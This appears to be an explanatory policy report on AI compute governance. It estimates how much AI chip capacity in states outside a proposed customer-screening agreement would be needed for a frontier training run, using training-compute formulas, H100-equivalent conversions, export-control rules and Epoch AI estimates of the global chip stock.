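# How much compute outside an agreement's customer-screening rules is enough for a frontier AI training run

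## What a coverage gap is and how training compute is counted

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for compute legally require companies that run cloud services and data centres to establish who is using their AI chips and to report certain uses to a government. The term comes from banking, where it refers to the checks that banks make on account holders to catch money laundering. In AI, the purpose is to let governments see who is training very capable models. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and many developers rent those chips, so providers are well placed to identify them.

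Some proposed international agreements on AI would have every member state adopt customer-screening rules, but an agreement binds only the states that join it. A jurisdiction that stays out is a holdout, and the AI computing capacity located there is uncovered compute. Providers of uncovered compute need not ask customers who they are or tell any government about the large jobs they host. The coverage gap is what that compute makes possible. The most important case is a frontier training run, one about as large as those that produced the most capable current models.

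Expressing the gap as a percentage would be misleading, though simpler, because it leaves out how many chips holdouts have and how those chips are divided among them. If holdouts have 2 percent of the world's AI chips, that is ample for a frontier run when the world total is large enough, but no single developer can do much with those chips if they are spread across ten thousand universities and small firms that each own a handful.

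### The duties, and where they stand in law

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rules for infrastructure as a service (IaaS), cloud businesses that give customers remote use of servers, storage and networks. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024), US providers would have to run a "Customer Identification Program" with set procedures for identifying foreign customers, and report dealings with foreign persons that could lead to the training of certain AI models. *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, also lists a duty to keep records and describes the models as large ones with potential for malicious use in cyberspace. The duties would extend to foreign companies that resell US cloud services. Because they concern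 only foreign customers, an agreement meant to catch every large training run would have to go further.

The proposal has not become law. The policy database AGORA, in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, listed it as not enacted on the basis of a copy from March 2025. The newsletter ChinaTalk was still urging Congress or the Commerce Department to implement it some time after that, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

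The US government has meanwhile attached KYC conditions to individual export licences for chips. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), licences for certain Middle Eastern countries carried security and reporting requirements, and KYC measures were among the conditions for approving sales of certain chips to China. Two members of Congress introduced a Cloud Security Act in June 2026. IANS reported in *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) that the bill would allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, but this reporting would be voluntary, unlike compliance with a KYC rule.

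The biggest change came in November 2026, through export controls. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers those controls. It requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre in the world that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including indirect ownership. Operators that already serve companies covered by the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence.

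An operator in Norway or Kenya that wants advanced US chips must therefore know a good deal about its tenants. This requirement is still narrower than the KYC duties in the 2024 proposal. It depends on where the tenant's corporate family is headquartered, regardless of what the tenant is training, with an exemption for the recommender systems of online shops and social media. A single government imposed it, and no international agreement with KYC duties for compute is in force.

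### Why an agreement among some states leaves a gap

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sketches how reporting between states could work. The scheme covers the use of thousands of AI chips for several months and exempts small users. Developers report their large models, data centres declare their large users and how much computing those users did, and states declare the large clusters on their territory. Inspectors then check each declaration for omissions.

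In a holdout, neither the data centre nor the state declares anything, and a developer that wants to stay hidden won't volunteer a report. Members would have to rely on satellite images, informants and espionage. Baker and colleagues think states might be able to use their intelligence agencies this way without anyone's consent, but say it is unclear how well this would work. Satellite images are likely to reveal a large data centre, but finding out from outside who rents it and for what is much harder.

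KYC duties alone don't prohibit training runs, so a run in a holdout need not break any rule. The problem for members is that they don't know about it and, if the agreement also caps the size of runs, that the cap doesn't apply there.

### Location, ownership and use

A chip can sit in a data centre in country A, belong to a company from country B, and be rented over the internet by a developer from country C. A can regulate the building and its operator, B the company, and C the developer. Whether the agreement covers the chip depends on which of these three facts triggers the duty to screen customers. If location triggers it, the chip is covered only if A is a member. If ownership triggers it, B's membership is enough, even if A has not joined.

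US policy has used all three triggers. The 2024 proposal depends on ownership, since it applies to US providers and their resellers. The main part of the November 2026 rule depends on use, based on where the customer is headquartered. A second part depends on location. Stan reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) that advanced chips bound for Brazil, Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia now require an export licence. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, so this part also depends on ownership.

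Before November, US export controls did not apply to providing computing capacity over a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security had reached that conclusion in 2009 and again in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not import a restricted chip could therefore rent the same chip in a third country, and many did. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a US effort, prompted by the Chinese model Kimi K3, to map this legal renting.

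ChinaTalk estimated that China could remotely access computing capacity equivalent to about 1 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. That is more than a third of all the computing power in its estimate for China. The range is 600,000 to 1.8 million H100s. One cluster in the estimate, in Johor, Malaysia, has roughly the A-B-C shape and involves the American company Oracle and the Chinese company ByteDance.

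Whether compute is uncovered, as defined above, depends on where the chips are. A developer from a member state can therefore rent chips in a holdout just as a local developer can, unless its own government forbids it. A holdout developer that rents chips in a member state comes under that state's KYC rules. A state that controls the supply of chips can also extend customer checks to a holdout without the holdout's consent by making them a condition of sale, as the November rule in effect does. This is less effective against a holdout that makes its own chips or already has enough of them.

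### The formula for training compute

Whether a given quantity of uncovered chips is enough depends on the size of the training run, which is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and training compute is the total number of these operations in a run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, in FLOP per second, then corresponds to the speedometer reading. The totals are so large that people write them in the form 6e25, which means 6 followed by 25 zeros.

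The formula is:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

The number of chips is the number used in the run, which may be fewer than the data centre holds. Peak speed is the most operations per second that one chip can do, according to its specifications. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into useful work during the run. It is always well below 100 percent, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because a fault in one machine can halt thousands of others. Time is the length of the run in seconds.

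A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, meaning how many binary digits (bits) it uses to store each number. An 8-bit number is less precise than a 16-bit one but takes half the space, and a chip can usually process about twice as many per second. An H100 does about 1e15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and about 2e15 in 8-bit. (Nvidia also advertises figures twice as high, but these rely on sparsity, a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero and that large training runs seldom use.) An 8-bit operation and a 16-bit operation count the same toward the FLOP total, so an estimate that leaves out the format can be wrong by a factor of two.

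Now take 10,000 H100s that train in 8-bit arithmetic for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, and so:

10,000 × 2e15 × 0.4 × 7.8e6 ≈ 6e25 FLOP

The 40 percent utilisation is an assumption. At 30 percent the run comes to about 4.7e25 FLOP, and at 50 percent to about 7.8e25. Using 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilisation would halve the total to about 3e25. In practice the reduction is often smaller, because it is harder to keep a chip busy near its 8-bit peak.

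In the formula, a developer can make up for having fewer chips by running them longer, and the reverse. Five thousand H100s over 180 days also give 6e25 FLOP, and so do 90,000 over ten days. It is often easier to multiply chips by time and count in accelerator-months. One accelerator-month is one accelerator, or AI chip, available to one developer for one month. With the assumptions above, one H100 delivers about 2e21 FLOP in a month, so the example run takes 30,000 accelerator-months.

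### H100-equivalents

A holdout's data centres will probably contain several kinds of chip. The common way to add them up is to convert each to H100-equivalents (H100e). ChinaTalk, following the research group Epoch AI, does this by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100. The values below for the two Huawei Ascend chips, the A100 and the H20 follow from ChinaTalk's counts of chips in China. The B200 value is Epoch AI's, as reported by ChinaTalk.

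| Chip | One chip in H100e | Chips that make up 10,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | about 67,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | about 32,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.34 | about 30,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | about 13,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 2.5 | about 4,000 |

The H100e unit measures only arithmetic speed, but memory, the links between chips and software quality also affect what a chip can do. The standard example is the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market with slow arithmetic, to satisfy US export limits, but very fast memory. Its H100e value is low, yet ChinaTalk judges it arguably better than an H100 at running trained models.

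The number formats a chip supports also affect how much training compute it delivers. The A100 can do 8-bit arithmetic only on whole numbers, but developers train large models in floating point, so they generally have to use it in 16-bit mode. In the example above, a fleet of A100s counted as 10,000 H100e would deliver about 3e25 FLOP instead of 6e25.

US export rules use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits per operation. An H100 scores about 16,000 TPP at either 16-bit or 8-bit precision (1,000 × 16 or 2,000 × 8). The November 2026 rule applies above 12 million TPP, which is only about 750 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that data centres linked to work as a unified whole count together towards that threshold.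 TPP, like H100e, measures speed, so comparing either with a training run in FLOP requires a utilisation rate and a length of time.

### Which computing counts

A model goes through several phases, and each uses chips differently. In pre-training, the model learns general knowledge and skills from a very large dataset, usually in one long run on many connected chips. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, often on a narrower set of examples and usually with far less compute. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives scores, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. A single request takes very little compute, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that a popular model's requests can add up to far more than its training took.

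The same article notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring "training compute". Published estimates typically count the final pre-training run and leave out test runs and fine-tuning, whereas the EU's AI Act counts all compute meant to improve the model before release, including compute used to produce synthetic data. The article also describes the later stages of training as using far less compute than pre-training. That assumption is weaker now that developers put much more compute into reinforcement learning.

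Development compute is a broader measure that includes all the compute used to create a model, including experiments and failed runs. A developer could do its experiments openly in a member state, in runs too small to report, and need a holdout's uncovered chips only for the final run. A developer that wanted to hide the whole project would need enough uncovered chips for all its development compute.

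### Three candidate measures of the gap

The simplest measure is total uncovered capacity, which is the sum of all AI chips in all holdouts, in H100e, used as the input to the formula. A second candidate is the largest uncovered campus, meaning one or more neighbouring data-centre buildings that could work as one cluster. This measure reflects the need for chips in a training run to exchange data constantly, which is easiest when they are close together. The third is the number of accelerator-months that one developer can actually use, given how many chips other customers leave available and how long the developer can keep them.

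The three can differ widely for the same place. For example, a holdout might have 50,000 H100e in total, including 12,000 on its largest campus, where a newcomer could rent 4,000 for six months. Under the assumptions above, a 90-day run would provide about 3e26 FLOP using the total capacity and about 7.5e25 using the campus. The newcomer's 24,000 accelerator-months would provide about 5e25, a sixth of the figure for total capacity. The rentable amount is also the hardest to find out, because it depends on contracts that providers in a holdout have no duty to disclose.

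## How much compute a frontier model takes

A "frontier training run" can mean a run as large as the largest so far, a run large enough to match today's best models, or a run large enough to reach a fixed level of dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. The compute needed can differ by a factor of ten or more depending on the meaning. Members of an agreement who want to track the biggest projects need to know the size of the largest runs, while those who worry about what a model built in a holdout could do need to know how much compute a given capability takes. That amount falls over time even as the largest runs grow.

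### The largest runs, and how anyone knows their size

Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. That is roughly eight times the 6e25 FLOP run calculated earlier. Larger runs may exist, because Epoch AI can list only the runs it can estimate, and leading developers rarely publish their training compute.

The quality of a training compute estimate depends on what the developer has disclosed. In a mid-2025 list of 33 models trained with at least 1e25 FLOP, Epoch AI had the firmest figures for models whose developers had published both the parameter count (the number of adjustable values in the model) and the amount of training text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens,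 which gives about 3.8e25 FLOP.

For other models, Epoch AI has to estimate compute from the training hardware. It estimated 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4 this way. For Grok-3, it estimated 4.6e26 FLOP from training time, available hardware, and statements by xAI and Musk. Sometimes the only evidence is a comment about training cost. Anthropic said Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which is compatible with anything from 1.1e25 to 1e26 FLOP.

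If a developer reveals nothing useful, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate the undisclosed model's compute. Epoch AI checked the method by leaving out models with known compute one at a time and estimating their compute from their scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI does not use this method for reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores may relate to training compute differently. Leading models are now generally reasoning models, so the method is of little use for estimating frontier compute.

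Two methods give very different estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The estimate from test scores is 6.4e25 FLOP. In a separate analysis of costs, Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40 percent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, that comes to between 1.2e26 and 5.7e26 FLOP, or two to nine times the estimate from test scores.

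OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably took more compute to train than Grok 4. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip) but would not discuss the model's internal details. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive gave about the same number and identified the chips as Grace Blackwell, the generation after the H100. At about 2.5 H100e each, 100,000 of these chips equal about 250,000 H100e.

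The developer's chip count leaves the length of the run, the utilisation and the number format unknown, so the total is uncertain by a factor of eight. Ninety days at 40 percent utilisation would give about 1.6e27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic and 8e26 in 16-bit. A 60-day run in 16-bit at 30 percent would come to 4e26, less than Grok 4 took, while 180 days in 8-bit at 40 percent would come to 3e27.

Less evidence is available for Anthropic's Mythos, from spring 2026. Commentators on internet forums have estimated its compute from the chips Anthropic probably had. One assumed the run used a third of a large Amazon data centre for three months at 30 percent utilisation, and estimated 5e26 FLOP. Another assumed the equivalent of 200,000 H100s for three months at 40 percent utilisation, and estimated 1.3e27 FLOP. These are guesses about how much of its computing capacity a company would commit to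 one run. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as a "Mythos-class" model, so it may fall in the same rough range.

A reasonable estimate for the largest runs of 2026 is therefore 1e27 FLOP, though it could be off by a factor of two or three in either direction. If it is right, runs of this size arrived slightly ahead of forecast. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), Epoch AI data analyst Josh You expected no new pre-training run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027. However, that forecast covered only pre-training, and Astra's total may include a good deal of reinforcement learning.

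### The best model need not be the largest

In 2025, a developer could match the best models with far less compute than the largest runs used. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, even though it performed better on many useful tasks. Epoch AI gave no exact figure for GPT-5, but noted that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4 used 2.1e25 FLOP, so those models used less than about 6e25 FLOP, or an eighth of Grok 4's compute.

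The reason was that developers changed how they trained models. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in all later training. Then developers learned to train reasoning models, and Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques gave the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, $20 million of pre-training followed by $2 million of training with reasoning techniques would produce a model as good as one that had $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training without them. Epoch AI calls the factor of ten a rough estimate from limited data and says it varies with the test.

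OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and got better results. According to Epoch AI, it lacked the time, training data and compute for the necessary experiments, and it faced pressure from competitors. Epoch AI expected this saving to be temporary because developers were increasing reinforcement learning so fast that it would soon use about as much compute as pre-training. Further progress would then require larger total runs again. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. Brockman's remark about 100,000 GPUs is consistent with that prediction.

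In 2026 the best models again seem to be among the largest, so 1e27 FLOP works as the figure for both meanings of "frontier". But in early 2024, people expected the next generation of models to need far more than 1e26 FLOP. A holdout with only enough chips for 1e26 FLOP would have looked harmless then, yet it could have trained a leading model in 2025. Another technique that lets a smaller training run produce a leading model could create the same opportunity, and members of an agreement would probably learn of it only after somebody had used it.

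### Converting 1e27 FLOP to chips

Rearranging the formula for training compute gives the number of chips:

number of chips = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × time)

For 1e27 FLOP in 90 days, in 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilisation, this is:

1e27 ÷ (2e15 × 0.4 × 7.8e6) ≈ 160,000 H100e

In 16-bit arithmetic, the run needs about 320,000 accelerators. You's estimate in the Transformer article, at least 200,000 GPUs and likely more, falls between the 8-bit and 16-bit figures. The 8-bit run takes about 480,000 accelerator-months, which would cost roughly $700 million at $2 per H100-hour, the typical cloud price in Epoch AI's cost estimates.

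The table gives the H100e needed for 1e27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic at other durations and rates of utilisation.

| Utilisation | 60 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 480,000 | 320,000 | 160,000 |
| 30 percent | 320,000 | 210,000 | 110,000 |
| 40 percent | 240,000 | 160,000 | 80,000 |
| 50 percent | 190,000 | 130,000 | 64,000 |

Every entry doubles if the run uses 16-bit arithmetic and halves if it takes 5e26 FLOP. A developer in a holdout might well accept a longer run to use fewer chips, although Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months.

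Forty percent may be too high for an inexperienced team or weaker hardware. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15 to 35 percent for pre-training at two Chinese companies. They assumed the chips were H800s, which match the H100's peak speed but have slower memory and links to other chips. For reinforcement learning they assumed much less, 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. The model spends most of that phase generating text to attempt tasks, which keeps a chip's arithmetic units less busy than training does.

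Utilisation matters more as reinforcement learning makes up more of a training run. Suppose half of a 1e27 FLOP run is pre-training at 40 percent utilisation and the other half is reinforcement learning at 10 percent. The pre-training takes 240,000 accelerator-months and the reinforcement learning takes 960,000. The total of 1.2 million is two and a half times what the run would take at 40 percent throughout. Finishing in 90 days would require 400,000 H100e.

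For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, and that it split its compute that year roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development (R&D). A run on 160,000 H100e would have used less than a fifth of the R&D half. xAI (now SpaceXAI), the smallest of the five developers in the estimate, had about 615,000 H100e in total.

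### The largest runs grow while a fixed capability gets cheaper

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90 percent confidence interval is four to six times a year. Developers achieved this growth by using more chips at once, training for longer and buying faster chips. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 1e26 FLOP was Grok-3, in February 2025. Extrapolating the trend gives about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

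The compute used in the largest training runs may not keep growing fivefold a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5 times a year, so the largest runs can sustain fivefold growth only if each new one uses a larger share of the world's chips or lasts longer. Longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI, but runs cannot get much longer.

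Compute also appears to have grown more slowly across OpenAI's own models. If Astra took between 8e26 and 1.6e27 FLOP, it used 40 to 75 times as much compute as GPT-4, which was released three and a half years earlier. That is growth of about threefold a year. Two models with uncertain estimates are weak evidence, but the rate is consistent with Epoch AI's observation that compute had grown more slowly for the best models than for the largest.

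Algorithmic progress, which includes better model designs, data and training methods, reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), citing 2024 work by Ho and colleagues, says this requirement falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 1e27 FLOP now would take about 3.3e26 FLOP in a year and 1.1e26 FLOP in two.

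That rate is much less certain than the growth of the largest runs, partly because the work Barnett cites predates reasoning models. If a single family of techniques cut pre-training compute tenfold, and went from novelty to standard practice within about a year, that would be faster than threefold a year, though it could be a one-off. The rate also depends a great deal on the capability chosen. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the level. Running costs aren't training compute, and they also fall for other reasons, such as cheaper chips, but a hundredfold spread is a reason not to assume one rate for every dangerous capability.

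Another problem, which Epoch AI leaves open, is how to account for the compute used to generate training data. A small model can improve by training on text that a larger model produced. Its own training run then looks very efficient because the larger model's compute is not counted. A developer in a holdout gets this part of the saving only if it has access to a stronger model.

The next table applies each rate for three years, starting from 160,000 H100e for a 90-day run today and keeping the same 8-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilisation. The twofold and fivefold reductions are assumptions on either side of Barnett's figure.

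| H100e needed for a 90-day run | Now | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run, growing 5 times a year | 160,000 | 800,000 | 4 million | 20 million |
| Largest run, growing 3 times a year | 160,000 | 480,000 | 1.4 million | 4.3 million |
| Today's capability, falling 2 times a year | 160,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Today's capability, falling 3 times a year | 160,000 | 54,000 | 18,000 | 6,000 |
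| Today's capability, falling 5 times a year | 160,000 | 32,000 | 6,400 | 1,300 |

The holdout from the earlier example has 50,000 H100e in total. A 90-day run on all of them would use about 3e26 FLOP, a third as much as today's largest runs. If the holdout never bought another chip and the largest runs grew fivefold a year, its run would be a little over 1 percent of the largest in two years. But the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so the same chips could produce a model as capable as today's best after little more than a year. Whether the holdout's coverage gap is closing or opening therefore depends on whether the agreement is meant to prevent runs close in size to the largest at the time or models as capable as today's best.

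Matching older models now takes a small share of a large data center's compute. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month in 16-bit arithmetic. GPT-4's original training run took 90 to 100 days. The comparison holds the number of operations fixed, so it leaves out algorithmic progress.

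An agreement that limited members' compute would hold back the largest training runs but might do little to stop the compute needed for a given capability from falling. Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in the open-weight model families Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the original experiments had needed. About half of the improvements could have been developed on eight H100s. Nine took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and needed only a brief test.

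Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the catalogue of algorithmic improvements has gaps that probably make research appear to need less compute than it does. It covers published successes and omits failed attempts, much of the later work of checking that an idea still helps at large scale, and improvements that companies kept secret for their closed models. Among the improvements that took a non-negligible amount of compute, the number of operations also grew about 2.5 times a year. If that continues, the typical experiment in 2028 would use about 1e24 FLOP, which a limit on compute could affect.

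### The final run and the work before it

All of these figures are for the final run, which is a small part of what developers spend. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments at various scales, basic research, producing synthetic data, and training unreleased models.

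The $5 billion figure comes from press reports of documents shown to investors, which included a projection for the last quarter of the year. It also depends on how many years OpenAI spread the cost of research compute over, which Epoch AI assumed was two. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the $500 million, and estimates of its cluster size and training time span wide ranges.

Better evidence came in January 2026, when the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and had to disclose their R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the cost of training the companies' released models. To estimate that cost, they converted each model's training compute into chip-hours and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per hour. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

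| Company | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs | Total as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6 percent | about 10 |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3 percent | about 8 |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6 percent | about 4.4 |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu could only narrow its training cost to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 percent. This is a lower bound because Denain and Wu could not remove the experiments for those models from the total.

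A multiple based on spending applies better to accelerator-months than to FLOP, because developers rent chips by the hour whether or not they are in use. Denain and Wu note that chips sit idle more often during experiments than in a final run, so the multiple for total development is smaller in FLOP. If a developer needs 480,000 accelerator-months for a final run of 1e27 FLOP, the whole programme takes 2.1 million at MiniMax's ratio and 5 million at OpenAI's. Spread over a year, that is between 180,000 and 420,000 H100e running continuously.

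Anthropic's reported spending suggests that this figure is about right. Epoch AI cites a report that the company spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025. At $2 per H100-hour, that would pay for 2.8 million accelerator-months, although much of Anthropic's computing runs on other chips at other prices.

A holdout developer starting from scratch should expect to need several times the compute of its final run, because it has to find out which designs work at large scale and some of its attempts will fail. GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, and experiments helped make that possible. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's total development compute was probably higher, since OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. That spending also covered a video generator and research on future models, so a developer that wanted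 a single language model could probably manage on less than ten times its final run.

Developers who follow the leaders can skip many experiments by learning from them, and Denain and Wu list several ways to do so. Ideas spread through papers and rumours, outsiders can study a model's behaviour to infer how it was built, and followers can train on a leading model's outputs. Knowing that something is possible also helps a team decide where to put its effort. If followers save on experiments, final training runs should take up a larger share of their spending than of the leaders'. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider their sample of three companies too small to settle the question.

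The share is an imperfect test in any case, because a follower that saves money on one set of experiments may spend it on another. Its share would then stay the same even though it had reached the same capability for much less. In absolute terms, Z.ai spent $216 million on compute for all its models and experiments, and OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much in 2024. Z.ai's spending was enough to rent about 12,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour. The $216 million leaves out any hardware the company owned, though Denain and Wu think it relied mainly on rented compute.

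Z.ai was still behind, but perhaps not by much. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 its GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity and matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Z.ai may have spent far more on that model than on the ones in Denain and Wu's study, so the two figures do not show how much a developer must spend to catch up. Still, they make it unlikely that every follower must repeat the leaders' whole research programme.

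A follower can reduce the compute for its final run by waiting, and the compute for the experiments around it by copying other developers. A follower that starts a year from now, needs a third of today's compute for the same capability, and has MiniMax's ratio of total spending to spending on final runs would use about 710,000 accelerator-months, or 59,000 H100e for a year. A developer that tried to match today's largest run immediately, with OpenAI's ratio, would use seven times as much. If the follower did its experiments in member states, it would need uncovered chips only for the final run, which would take about 160,000 accelerator-months.

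## Total uncovered capacity as the measure

Whether holdouts have enough compute for a run on 160,000 H100e depends first on their total uncovered capacity, which is their combined H100e. The uncovered share is that total divided by the world stock of AI chips. An agreement with 99 percent coverage has an uncovered share of 1 percent.

### What a total can rule out

Total uncovered capacity sets an upper limit on the size of a training run outside the rules, because no developer can train on more chips than the holdouts have. Suppose one developer obtained every uncovered chip, ran them all for nine months at 50 percent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, and lost no efficiency from having them in different places. It would still need about 43,000 H100e to reach 1e27 FLOP. If the holdouts together have fewer than that, nobody can match the largest runs of 2026 on uncovered chips. The threshold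 is lower for members who worry about capability rather than run size. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, about 14,000 H100e would be enough to match today's best models in a year.

Members can also estimate the total without a holdout's help. A handful of companies design most of the world's AI chips, and they report their revenue to investors. Firms in Taiwan package almost all the advanced chips, so most chips cross at least one border on the way to a data centre. Customs offices record these shipments.

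### The world stock

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's later figures imply about 20 million at the end of 2025. For example, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns around 5 million, roughly a quarter of the total.

These are estimates, because chip companies seldom publish how many chips they sell. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) uses methods that vary by designer. For Nvidia and AMD, it divides revenue by estimated average prices. For Google, it starts from what the company's supplier Broadcom tells investors about AI revenue. The Amazon figure is based largely on the size of two data-centre campuses that Amazon runs for Anthropic, and the Huawei figure on the work of outside analysts. According to Epoch AI's *AI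 Chip Sales*, most of the resulting 90 percent intervals span a factor of about two. The world total is probably somewhat more certain than the figures for individual chips, because some of the errors cancel out.

The count includes only chips from those five designers, so it misses those from smaller Chinese ones. It also doesn't subtract chips that have worn out, though this matters little when most of the stock is less than two years old. A bigger problem is that it counts chips when they're delivered, which can be weeks or months before they come online. If the lag is three months and the stock is growing 2.5-fold a year, about a fifth of the chips in the count aren't running yet.

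The figure of 20 million H100e is for the end of 2025 and is already well out of date. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At about that rate, the stock will reach roughly 50 million H100e at the end of 2026. Emberson, in the older *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which would give 66 million. Recent sales figures are consistent with rapid growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's chips in the third quarter of its 2026 financial year, a tenth of the end-2025 stock. Growth could also pick up again, because Nvidia had only just begun shipping Rubin, its next generation of chips, and Epoch AI had no Rubin sales to count as of July.

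### Where the chips are and who owns them

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an October 2026 estimate based on customs records and domestic production data. By this estimate, 72 percent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18 percent for everyone else. The American share is rising and was 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same estimate. The report adds that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of their computing power, because it relies on weaker chips.

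The next table applies these shares to the end-2025 stock. The results are approximate because the shares include some 2026 chips. The last column gives the number of 90-day runs of 1e27 FLOP that the uncovered chips could do at once, with each run using 160,000 H100e.

| States in the agreement | Uncovered share | Uncovered H100e | Simultaneous runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US alone | 28 percent | 5.6 million | 35 |
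| The US and China | 18 percent | 3.6 million | 22 |
| Every state except China | 10 percent | 2 million | 12 |
| Every state except holdouts with 1 percent between them | 1 percent | 200,000 | 1 |

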